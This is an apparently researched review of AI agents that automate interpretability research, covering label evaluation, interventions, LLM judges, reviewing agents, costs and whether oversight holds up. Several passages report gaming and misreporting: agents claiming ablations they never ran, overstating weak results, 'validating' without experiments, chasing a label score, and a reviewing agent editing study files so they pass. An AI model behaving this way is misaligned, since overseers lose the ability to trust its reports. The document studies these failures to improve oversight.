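None of this proves that the LLM judges took the shortcut. For each judge, Chen found 16 examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the judges got nearly all of them right. A separate test also did not show that these cues change which features score best. A reviewer should therefore trust a comparison between two labels more than the level of a score. To help readers interpret the level, Chen recommends reporting the judge's score alongside the best score possible without the label. Shuffling the labels is another useful control. On text without the middle-token cue, shuffling reduced one automated scorer's correlation from 0.33 to 0.01, which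 shows that the scorer was using the labels.

Another control is to run the pipeline on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had an automatic pipeline label the features. In many settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. The labels may have been accurate, since a feature of a random network can still respond consistently to a certain word. But such a feature doesn't reveal what a model learned in training, so a high average score can't show that an agent has found anything important.

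### Intervening to test a causal claim

A label can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model never uses that neuron for the task being studied. Anyone who plans to edit the model needs to intervene on the neuron to find out whether the model uses it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's labels identify the neurons that represent a concept, such as the year in "The year after 2023 is". They took the neurons whose labels mentioned the concept and replaced their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represented the year, the model should have answered "2001" instead of "2024". On most tasks, this worked about as often as swapping the activations of random neurons. The only exception was labels about numbers. Swapping neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words worked much more often, so the model did have neurons that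 represented the concepts.

A failed intervention on one neuron is weak evidence against its label, because Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that could change the model's answer alone. Even the most compact sets they found contained hundreds of neurons. The failed interventions on whole groups chosen by label are a more serious problem, because someone using the labels to decide what to edit would do about as well picking neurons at random.

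A reviewer also can't infer the results of interventions from prediction scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score for how well an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention. Features that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be easier to describe by their effects, so a reviewer who discarded every label with a low fuzzing score would throw out some of the features that most need an intervention.

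Interventions are slower to check than predictions because each claim needs its own experiment. A badly designed experiment can also mislead, as nearly happened with Llama's backup head and Quirke's clock-time head.

A reviewer should also check whether the agent's own tests confirmed its explanation. If HyVE runs out of attempts without confirming a hypothesis, it keeps its latest one as a tentative explanation, which may look no different from a confirmed one in the final report. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible so that people can review them.

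### Comparing with ground truth

Researchers can check an explanation against ground truth only if somebody already knows the component's function. Khan and colleagues had to annotate their components by hand. Ground truth takes less work to get for a classifier's output neurons, because developers trained each one for a known function, such as identifying goldfish. However, output neurons are probably easier to label than those deeper in the network.

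A test like this measures the agent's general reliability but can't check its explanation of a new component. The result may also be misleading, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Khan and colleagues' benchmark. Published explanations of ordinary circuits are an alternative, but Haklay and colleagues found that they can be wrong or incomplete and that the agent may have memorised them.

One practical compromise would be to mix some components with known functions into the agent's normal workload without telling it which they are. Its error rate on those components would at least be measured under the same prompts, tools and time limits as the rest of its work.

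### Rerunning the study

Agents now write whole studies as well as labels, and a study can fail in ways that label scores would not detect. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove a component) when their code showed otherwise, which a reader could not have known from the report alone.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) propose checking studies with another agent, MechEvalAgent, which inspects a study's code and data along with its text. They tested it on 30 interpretability studies. An AI research agent had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published human projects.

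MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. It receives the study's plan, code, data and report, plus a guide to the code, and answers a three-part checklist of yes-or-no items.

1. **Coherence.** It checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter and whether the report gives any measure of uncertainty. For studies by agents, it also checks whether the agent did what it was told.
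2. **Reproducibility.** It runs each block of code and looks for errors. Then a fresh session repeats the study from the plan and code, without access to the original report. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which should agree to within 5%.
3. **Generalisability.** It gets up to three attempts to find another model, or other data, on which the finding still holds. If the study proposes a new method, it tries the method on a similar task.

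Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures make the studies look worse than they were, because failing one of many items was enough for a study to be counted. The agent studies passed about 75% of their items, and the human projects passed 79%. The clearest difference was that six of the ten human projects reported uncertainty, while none of the 20 agent studies did.

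Some of the faults were serious. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis about the Mary-and-John circuit, although the circuit achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the circuit the agent had identified as important had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In a third study, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

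### How well the reviewing agent did

Three of the authors also evaluated the studies with the same checklist, one person per study, and found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the human reviewers had missed. If all of its findings were real, it found 118 of the 138 known faults (86%), while the reviewers found 63%. The same overlap method used for two auditors suggests a total of about 153 faults (118 × 87/67), including about 15 that both the agent and the reviewers missed.

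The count of 51 is uncertain because an appendix gives the average number of faults per study that only MechEvalAgent found, and those averages add up to about 137 over the 30 studies. Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference. They rated the agent's assessments at over 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system and could see its reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

MechEvalAgent gave the same verdict as the human reviewer on 80% to 86% of items, depending on the type of study. Agreement by chance would also be high, because most items pass. Two reviewers who each failed a random quarter of the items would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A more informative comparison is with two weaker versions of the system, one that could read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Both failed far too many items, and their agreement with the human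 reviewer averaged about 45%.

Human reviewers and MechEvalAgent tended to notice different things. In one study, a reviewer criticised the research agent for switching to a larger model without justification, but MechEvalAgent checked the code and found that the switch happened only if the first model failed to load. In another, a reviewer noticed that the report presented the result from one translation task as an average over all the tasks, but MechEvalAgent missed this. Bai and colleagues think that people are still better at judging scope, novelty and interpretation.

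A reviewing agent also needs supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files so that the study would pass, although it was instructed not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tracked changes, which mostly solved the problem. The agent also tended to resolve ambiguous items in the study's favour. Because the replication uses the same model as the original work where possible, both sessions may make the same mistake and reach the same wrong result.

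Reproducing a result confirms only that the code gives that result. If a claim is about where an attention head attends, but the experiment tests whether the head matters, a perfect replication will repeat the error. Replication also needs complete files, which even published work may lack. For one of the human projects, MechEvalAgent found no code for two of the paper's experiments. Human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per study, and few people would spend that long on every study an agent produces.

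### Asking people, or a model in their place

People can notice that a label is confusing or irrelevant, which a formula can't detect, but they are expensive and make mistakes. Without cost-saving methods like those in Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdsourced study, researchers tend to save money by showing people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. This tests only recall, so the label "animals" would get full marks for a neuron that responds only to pets.

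Most studies therefore use an LLM judge. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the judge agrees with people, and raw agreement is a poor guide because two judges can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a language model made of many sub-networks chooses among them, reports 86% agreement between its LLM judge and people. With chance agreement of about 64%, the kappa is only 0.60.

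Two other studies help show how much the task matters. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) had people and models pick out the one text that didn't belong among a feature's examples, then correlated their success rates across 56 features. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models whether passages from a human rights case were enough to explain a classifier's decision and compared their answers with a legal expert's.

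| What the judges assessed | Measure | People with people | LLMs with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of circuit components (Khan and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Descriptions of a circuit's task (Khan and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Explanations of sub-network choice (*RouterInterp*) | Kappa | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The text that doesn't belong (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*) | Correlation | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
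| Legal passages (*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*) | Kappa | Not compared | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |

LLM judges did best in Khan and colleagues' study, where they only had to compare a description with a correct answer. They did worst on the legal passages, which required expert judgement. All of these samples are small. The legal study used 30 documents, and the 0.87 figure comes from two people and 40 features. The smallest model was the least reliable at finding the text that didn't belong, so using a smaller judge to save money may make the checks less reliable.

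An LLM judge can agree with people on average and still have a consistent bias. In the Gemma 2 comparison, the judge marked down human labels that contained careful qualifications. If an agent revises its labels against a judge with that bias, it will learn to leave the qualifications out. Before relying on an LLM judge, a reviewer should have people grade a sample that includes long, qualified and unusual labels, and look at where their grades differ from the judge's.

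### Choosing which labels to check

Nobody will check every label by hand, so the reviewer has to take a sample. Suppose an agent has labelled all 16,384 features of an SAE. A reviewer checks 200 labels at random and finds 30 (15%) wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%, so roughly 1,800 to 3,400 of all the labels are probably wrong. This estimate is precise enough to decide whether the labels are useful for browsing or whether one agent is much better than another.

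The interval is valid only if the reviewer's verdicts are correct. If an LLM judge rejects 10% of good labels and accepts 10% of bad ones, a true error rate of e produces an observed rate of 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e). An observed rate of 15% would then correspond to a true rate of 6.25%, well outside the interval. Measuring how often the judge is wrong may therefore be more useful than checking another few hundred labels.

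Now suppose that only 20 of the features matter for safety, perhaps because they affect whether the model deceives its users. A random sample of 300 labels includes any given feature with probability 300/16,384, or 1.8%. The chance that it misses all 20 is

(1 − 300/16,384)²⁰ ≈ 0.69.

The reviewer would need to check about 2,280 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, and almost all 16,384 to be confident of including every one. A good overall result also offers little reassurance about these features. If each label has a 15% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

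The reviewer should use a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, but should check every feature that matters for safety, and more thoroughly. If a quick check takes five minutes, 300 of them take 25 hours. The same time would allow 75 minutes for each of the 20 safety-relevant features, enough to test near misses, run interventions and get a second opinion.

Finding the 20 is difficult. It is safer to select features by what they do than to search the agent's labels for words like "deception". A search would miss a deception feature that the agent had labelled "formal apologies", which is the kind of mistake the reviewer most needs to catch. The reviewer can instead record which features are active when the model lies or handles a dangerous request, and which of them change its answer when steered. This will produce a longer list, with many false leads, but the list won't depend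 on the labels under test.

The reviewer can still use these extra checks to estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by its size. Suppose 500 features look relevant to safety, and the reviewer checks 100 of them and finds 50 wrong labels. Another 200 checks among the remaining 15,884 features find 30 wrong. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 27% (80/300), which makes the agent look much worse than it is overall. Weighting the two groups by size gives 16%. The reviewer should also report each group's error rate separately, because the weighted figure doesn't show that half of the labels checked in the safety-relevant group, where errors matter most, are wrong.

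## What the agents save in time and money

None of the papers on MAIA, HyVE, SAGE or the other agents in these tests compares how long researchers take with and without an agent. The claim that agents speed up interpretability research therefore rests on indirect evidence from label costs, practitioners' reports, and the effects of agents on programming and other AI research. This evidence suggests that agents have made labels and experiments cheap, but that checking them takes up much of the time saved.

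### The price of a label

Parkhamchuk and Payne paid $0.39 to $1.70 per feature to run their agent. At that rate, labelling all 16,384 features in their SAE would cost about $6,400 to $27,900. A long run used up to 350,000 tokens, and the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, so a stronger model would probably cost more.

MAIA costs about the same. When Oikarinen and colleagues reran it, it cost $0.65 per neuron for ResNet-50 and $1.16 for the vision transformer.

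Few figures exist for how long people take to do this work. Rott Shaham and colleagues reported how many rounds of experiments their eight researchers needed per neuron, but not how many hours. For circuits, the nearest figure is the one or two hours it takes to sort an attribution graph by hand. Researchers' pay gives a rough sense of scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, $1.70 buys 41 seconds of a researcher's time.

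If a researcher needed ten minutes per feature, labelling the whole SAE would take about 2,730 hours and cost $410,000. Hardly any team would pay for that, so using an agent doesn't save them $410,000. The realistic alternative is a one-shot pipeline, which scored about as well as the agent in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison. For routine labelling, the agent may therefore be an extra expense. It makes more sense to label everything with the cheaper method and use the agent on the features that matter most or have poor labels. Running it on 500 features would cost between $195 and $850.

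Checking the labels can easily cost more than producing them.

| Task | Cost per label |
|---|---|
| Agent labels an SAE feature (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | $0.39 to $1.70 |
| MAIA labels a vision neuron (Oikarinen and colleagues) | $0.65 to $1.16 |
| Online workers check a vision label against 90 images (Oikarinen and colleagues) | $0.72 |
| Researcher spends five minutes checking a label, at $150 an hour | $12.50 |

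Checking every feature in the SAE for five minutes each would take a researcher 1,365 hours and cost about $205,000, at least seven times as much as the agent. Checking a random sample of 300 would cost $3,750. The total cost therefore depends much more on how many labels the researcher checks than on the price of the agent.

### What practitioners report

Goodfire's account of its agent, Scribe, is the most detailed from a team that does interpretability research every day. In one early test, researchers gave Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE and the E. coli genome, and asked it to find interesting features. It found the ribosomal RNA feature that Goodfire and its collaborators had already described in the Evo 2 preprint. In other tests, Scribe found neurons that help GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, and steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations on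 smiling and frowning faces.

Agents also have knowledge that a specialist in neural networks may lack. Evo 2 behaves differently when it reaches the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent easily recognizes these as the three sequences that mark the end of a protein's code, while a machine learning researcher might have to ask a biologist.

Goodfire's main practical lesson was to let the agent work in a notebook, a document that runs code one block at a time and keeps the results in memory. An agent that writes ordinary scripts has to load the model again after every trivial error. If loading takes five minutes and the agent makes six mistakes, it wastes half an hour. A notebook also keeps the code, results and commentary in one file, which makes the experiment easier to review.

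Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a notebook but gave their agent a small set of fixed tools, which they expected to be cheaper and faster and to leave a record that people could read. They probably chose differently from Goodfire because labelling features means repeating nearly the same job thousands of times, whereas Goodfire's agent had a new problem each time.

Goodfire also runs several agents at once on the same open question. In research, a single useful finding can justify all the runs, whereas in software development running agents this way would be wasteful because they would get in one another's way. Parallel runs shorten the wait for a result but don't necessarily reduce the work, since somebody still has to read what each agent produced.

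Goodfire calls the resulting backlog "validation debt" and considers it less harmful in research than in software, where a program that nobody understands makes every later change harder. Researchers can ignore an unreviewed experiment, but then it hasn't saved them any work. Goodfire has tried to shorten the backlog by using other models to criticise experiments during or after a run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors these models miss.

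The company says its staff now spend more of their time planning, writing down decisions, supervising agents and reviewing their work, but it doesn't say how many hours the agents save. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan similarly argued that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. One agent he described "validated" a component by checking whether it was on a list, without running any experiments on the model. Someone who read only the agent's report would have thought the validation was finished when it still had to be done.

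### Agents that ran whole studies

Interpretability researchers spend much of their time on engineering, such as getting a model to run, fixing code and repeating an experiment with different settings. The best evidence that agents can do this unaided comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. Researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

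One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. This topic is close to interpretability, and the agent's study compared ways of steering a model. The other paper was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model, and separate funds for computing.

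The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran experiments that used hundreds of hours of computing time and wrote up the results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

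The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent.

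These faults are almost the opposite of those Goodfire saw in 2025, when agents tended to present weak results as successes. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to make results look better than they were. When a result in one run seemed to reverse the paper's conclusion, the agent checked its statistics and found the mistake. Newer models may be more honest about their results, but these two still couldn't tell whether a negative result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too weak.

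The agents used roughly $1,000 and $1,200 of their credit, excluding computing costs, which is about what seven or eight hours of a researcher's time costs at $150 an hour. Review would add $330 per study at the same rate, based on the 2.2 hours that Bai and colleagues' human reviewers needed. An agent could therefore save money if a researcher could reuse even a few days' worth of its code and reading. Kirgis and colleagues didn't measure this, but both reviewers praised the literature reviews and found some minor results relevant to their work.

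The engineering result should apply well to interpretability, which uses much the same tools. The rejections are harder to generalise from because they cover only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent found real data to test on.

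The agents also worked without scientific guidance, which is not how most teams would use them. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the persona agent to keep exploring. That might have rescued the project in a few minutes, or it might have been the start of six days of close supervision. The experiment can't show which.

### Research with an automatic score

Agents do much better when they can measure their own success. Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It could read the other agents' results before trying again.

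On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the original model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. Because that mean is zero if any fraction is zero, an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

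Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 6.4 hours would cost about $130. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the computing needed to train the models.

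This is weaker evidence of a saving than it looks, because the agents could test and revise their methods, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how well they worked. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The improvement itself seems real, since the top method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

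Few interpretability tasks have a score that an agent can safely pursue for 48 hours. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, for example, began trying to raise its label score instead of investigating the feature. MAIA's work on the dog classifier is better suited to such a long run, because test accuracy shows whether removing a neuron helped. An agent could similarly search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a model's behaviour, if someone tested the result on examples hidden from the agent.

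The $4 an hour doesn't include the work of building and checking the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine the results. In interpretability, designing a trustworthy score may be the slowest step.

### Evidence from programming

Programmers adopted agents earlier and in much larger numbers than interpretability researchers, so there are better measurements of how agents affected their work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has run two trials in which experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks and were randomly told whether they could use AI for each one.

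In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. The tools have changed too much for the 19% to describe current agents. But the gap between the developers' estimate and METR's measurement is still a reason to be cautious about practitioners' accounts, including those from interpretability teams.

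The second trial began in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks from the trial for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

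A trial with interpretability researchers would have the same problem. The trial could partly avoid it by giving everyone the same tasks, such as explaining a set of circuit components with known roles, and giving an agent to a randomly chosen half of the researchers. METR lists fixed tasks among the designs it might try next.

More output can also shift work to someone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company whose technology chief had asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), which rose from 21 to 44 a month per active developer, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46.

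The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people gain experience.

The effect on reviewers was clearer. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

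| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the thinner reviews caused no obvious collapse in quality. This is little comfort to interpretability researchers, because a wrong label can sit in a database for years without causing the crashes or customer complaints that often get faulty code fixed. Even in software, He and colleagues warn that their measures could miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

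### How much a partial takeover could save

Suppose an interpretability project takes ten weeks, including three weeks of labelling. If an agent does the labelling and nobody checks it, the project takes seven weeks, so the team works about 1.43 times as fast (10/7). A better or cheaper agent can't increase this speed-up as long as the other seven weeks stay the same. If a researcher spends one week checking the labels, a third of the time saved, the project takes eight weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.25.

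More generally, if s is the share of the work that the agent takes over and c is the fraction of the saved time that goes into checking, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s(1 − c)).

| Share of work taken over | No checking | Checking takes 1/3 of the time saved | Checking takes 2/3 | Checking takes 1.5 times the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
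| 80% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.71 |

The 30% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how interpretability researchers divide their time. The table still shows why time spent on checks affects the speed-up more as agents take on more of the work. If checks take a third of the saved time, they reduce the speed-up by about an eighth when the agent does 30% of the work, and by more than half when it does 80%. In the last column, the team would have been faster without the agent. This could happen if a reviewer had to repeat the agent's experiments and then work out why the results differed.

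The formula assumes that the team wants the same number of labels as before. If labels become almost free, it may find a use for many more. Kwa allows for this in a model of research at Anthropic, where staff in the second quarter of 2026 merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, one version of the model gives

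increase in research output = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83 times. With eight times as many labels and a 30% share, the same formula gives 8^0.3, or about 1.87, which is above the earlier limit of 1.43. That limit still applies if each label is useful only when combined with a fixed amount of other work.

For labels, the truth is probably closer to the limit in most projects. Kwa warns that agents lead people to write code that contributes little and that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for diagramming a project's tasks. Many of the 16,384 labels for an SAE would likewise contribute little, because nobody would look at them. The full set of labels would be worth more to a team searching the whole SAE for features related to deception, which would be very hard to do without them.

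Kwa estimates that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He presents this as a personal opinion that some of his colleagues dispute, and notes that the figure could be too high if AI writes longer code to do the same job. In a survey he cites, Anthropic's staff estimated that their own output had increased fourfold, while the company said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. These figures measure different things, since overall progress also depends on computing power, and none is specific to interpretability researchers. Anthropic said the acceleration came mainly from engineering rather than research judgement, which matches what Kirgis and colleagues found.

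## Whether the work can be handed over safely

One argument for handing interpretability research to agents is that large models contain too much for people to analyze by hand. Researchers have trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. If a person took five minutes to label each feature, labeling them all would take about 1.3 million hours. About 600 people were working full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Labeling this one SAE would take all 600 of them more than a year of full-time work.

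Without machine-written labels, then, most features would have no label. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a 2024 news article about MAIA, quotes Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who did not work on the project. He thought scaling up such methods could be "one of the most important routes to understanding and safely overseeing AI systems".

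This argument supports automation more clearly than it supports agents. A one-shot pipeline can label millions of features for much less money than agents can, and in one comparison its labels were about as good. The case for using agents is stronger for work that no fixed procedure covers, such as explaining a circuit or auditing a model.

Having no label for a feature can also be better than having a bad one, because researchers then know that they don't understand the feature. A team with 16 million unread labels may instead believe that it has examined the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, warn that automated pipelines can produce explanations that look rigorous and complete but aren't. Researchers may then trust them too much and overlook the flaws.

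A team can address this objection by treating the labels as leads to check. Suppose ten of an SAE's 16,384 features contribute to deception, and an agent flags 200 features as suspicious, including six of the ten. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flagged feature can check them all in about 17 hours and will find those six. If the reviewer had picked 200 features at random instead, the chance of finding none of the ten would have been 88%.

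The four features the agent missed become dangerous only if someone treats its list as complete. Rott Shaham and colleagues make this point about MAIA, writing that absence of evidence from the agent "is not evidence of absence". The list therefore works well for finding faults but doesn't help a team show that there are none.

### Five claims to defend

A team that wants to rely on an agent's work has to defend five claims.

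1. The agent is accurate enough for the task.
2. The team catches the agent's errors before anyone relies on them.
3. The agent does not mislead its overseers.
4. The agent's actions stay within bounds.
5. People remain able to check its work.

Strong evidence for one claim can partly make up for weak evidence for another. For example, if the team catches nearly every error, it can use a less accurate agent. The third claim is harder to replace, because an agent that misleads people could also distort the evidence for its accuracy.

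### Accurate enough for the task

The accuracy an agent needs depends on what a right answer is worth and what a wrong one costs. Let p be the chance that a label is right, B the benefit of acting on a right label and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting on the label without checking it makes sense only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (B + H).

If a right label saves two hours and a wrong one wastes one hour, using the label saves time on average when the probability p that it is right is above 1/3. If the harm from a wrong label is 1,000 times the benefit of a right one, p has to be above 99.9% for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm.

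The best evidence of accuracy comes from tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the labels, such as MAIA's improvement of the dog classifier. Agents have done well enough on several tasks to pass the first threshold, but no published result comes close to the second. Testing for the second would also take a lot of work, because even an agent that made no mistakes would need to label about 3,000 components with known roles before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.1%.

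A good test result can also go out of date. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating earlier analyses whenever the pipeline improves or someone trains the target model further. They also want pipelines to include a confidence estimate with each finding, and consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence.

### Catching errors in time

The strongest evidence that automated checks can catch errors comes from MechEvalAgent, a reviewing agent that found most of the faults people had found in 30 interpretability studies, and others they had missed. But reviewing agents need checking too. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that they don't yet have the tools to check the agents that would do it.

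A deeper problem is that checking can change which errors an agent makes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training an agent to satisfy human reviewers will leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. They are writing about agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and includes much of interpretability.

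Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a batch of work and reviewers catch 80 of them. Its developers train it to avoid the mistakes the reviewers caught, and afterwards it makes only five of that kind. It still makes the other 20, because nothing in its training discouraged them. The reviewers now find five mistakes instead of 80, so the agent seems far better. But 20 mistakes still get past them, and the share they catch has fallen from 80% to 20%.

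In most sciences, later work eventually exposes a mistake. Similarly, a wrong label may come to light when someone steers the feature and nothing happens. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a mistake leads a company to deploy a dangerous model, the harm may come before the correction.

Barez and colleagues suggest several safeguards. People would review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones an automated check had approved or flagged. A reviewer who knows that an explanation has passed may read it less carefully. Researchers would also repeat the analysis with different language models and review any explanation on which the models disagreed. Finally, they would plant components designed to fool the pipeline and check whether it was fooled.

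The survey suggests that people check a 5% sample of the 16 million labels, but that is 800,000 labels, or about 67,000 hours of work at five minutes each. Checking a few hundred labels would be enough to estimate the overall error rate. The survey also suggests that people concentrate on features whose descriptions sound relevant to safety, which works only if those descriptions are right.

### Shared blind spots

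An automated check is most useful when the judge and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose both tend to read sarcastic compliments as sincere. The agent may label a sarcasm feature "compliments", and the judge will find that the label fits the test sentences. A few sincere compliments among those sentences would expose the mistake, since the feature wouldn't activate on them. But a model that doesn't notice the difference has no particular reason to include any.

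There is good evidence that language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

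Using a judge from a different company helps less than you might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first set, and about seven points more often on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

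Part of this effect may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two accurate models may agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such mistakes can't easily explain the whole effect, because nearly every pair of models, including the weak ones, agreed more than chance would predict.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's similarity to its judge affects the scores the judge gives it. The paper measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answer, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated.

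Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for differences in accuracy.

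Neither study tested interpretability labels, and both used models that are now old. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so newer models may well have the same problem.

The effect on a labelling project could be large. If an agent gets 150 of 1,000 labels wrong, a judge that accepts 10% of wrong labels lets 15 through, while one that accepts 40% because it shares many of the agent's misunderstandings lets 60 through. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's mistakes against known answers separately for each model it marks.

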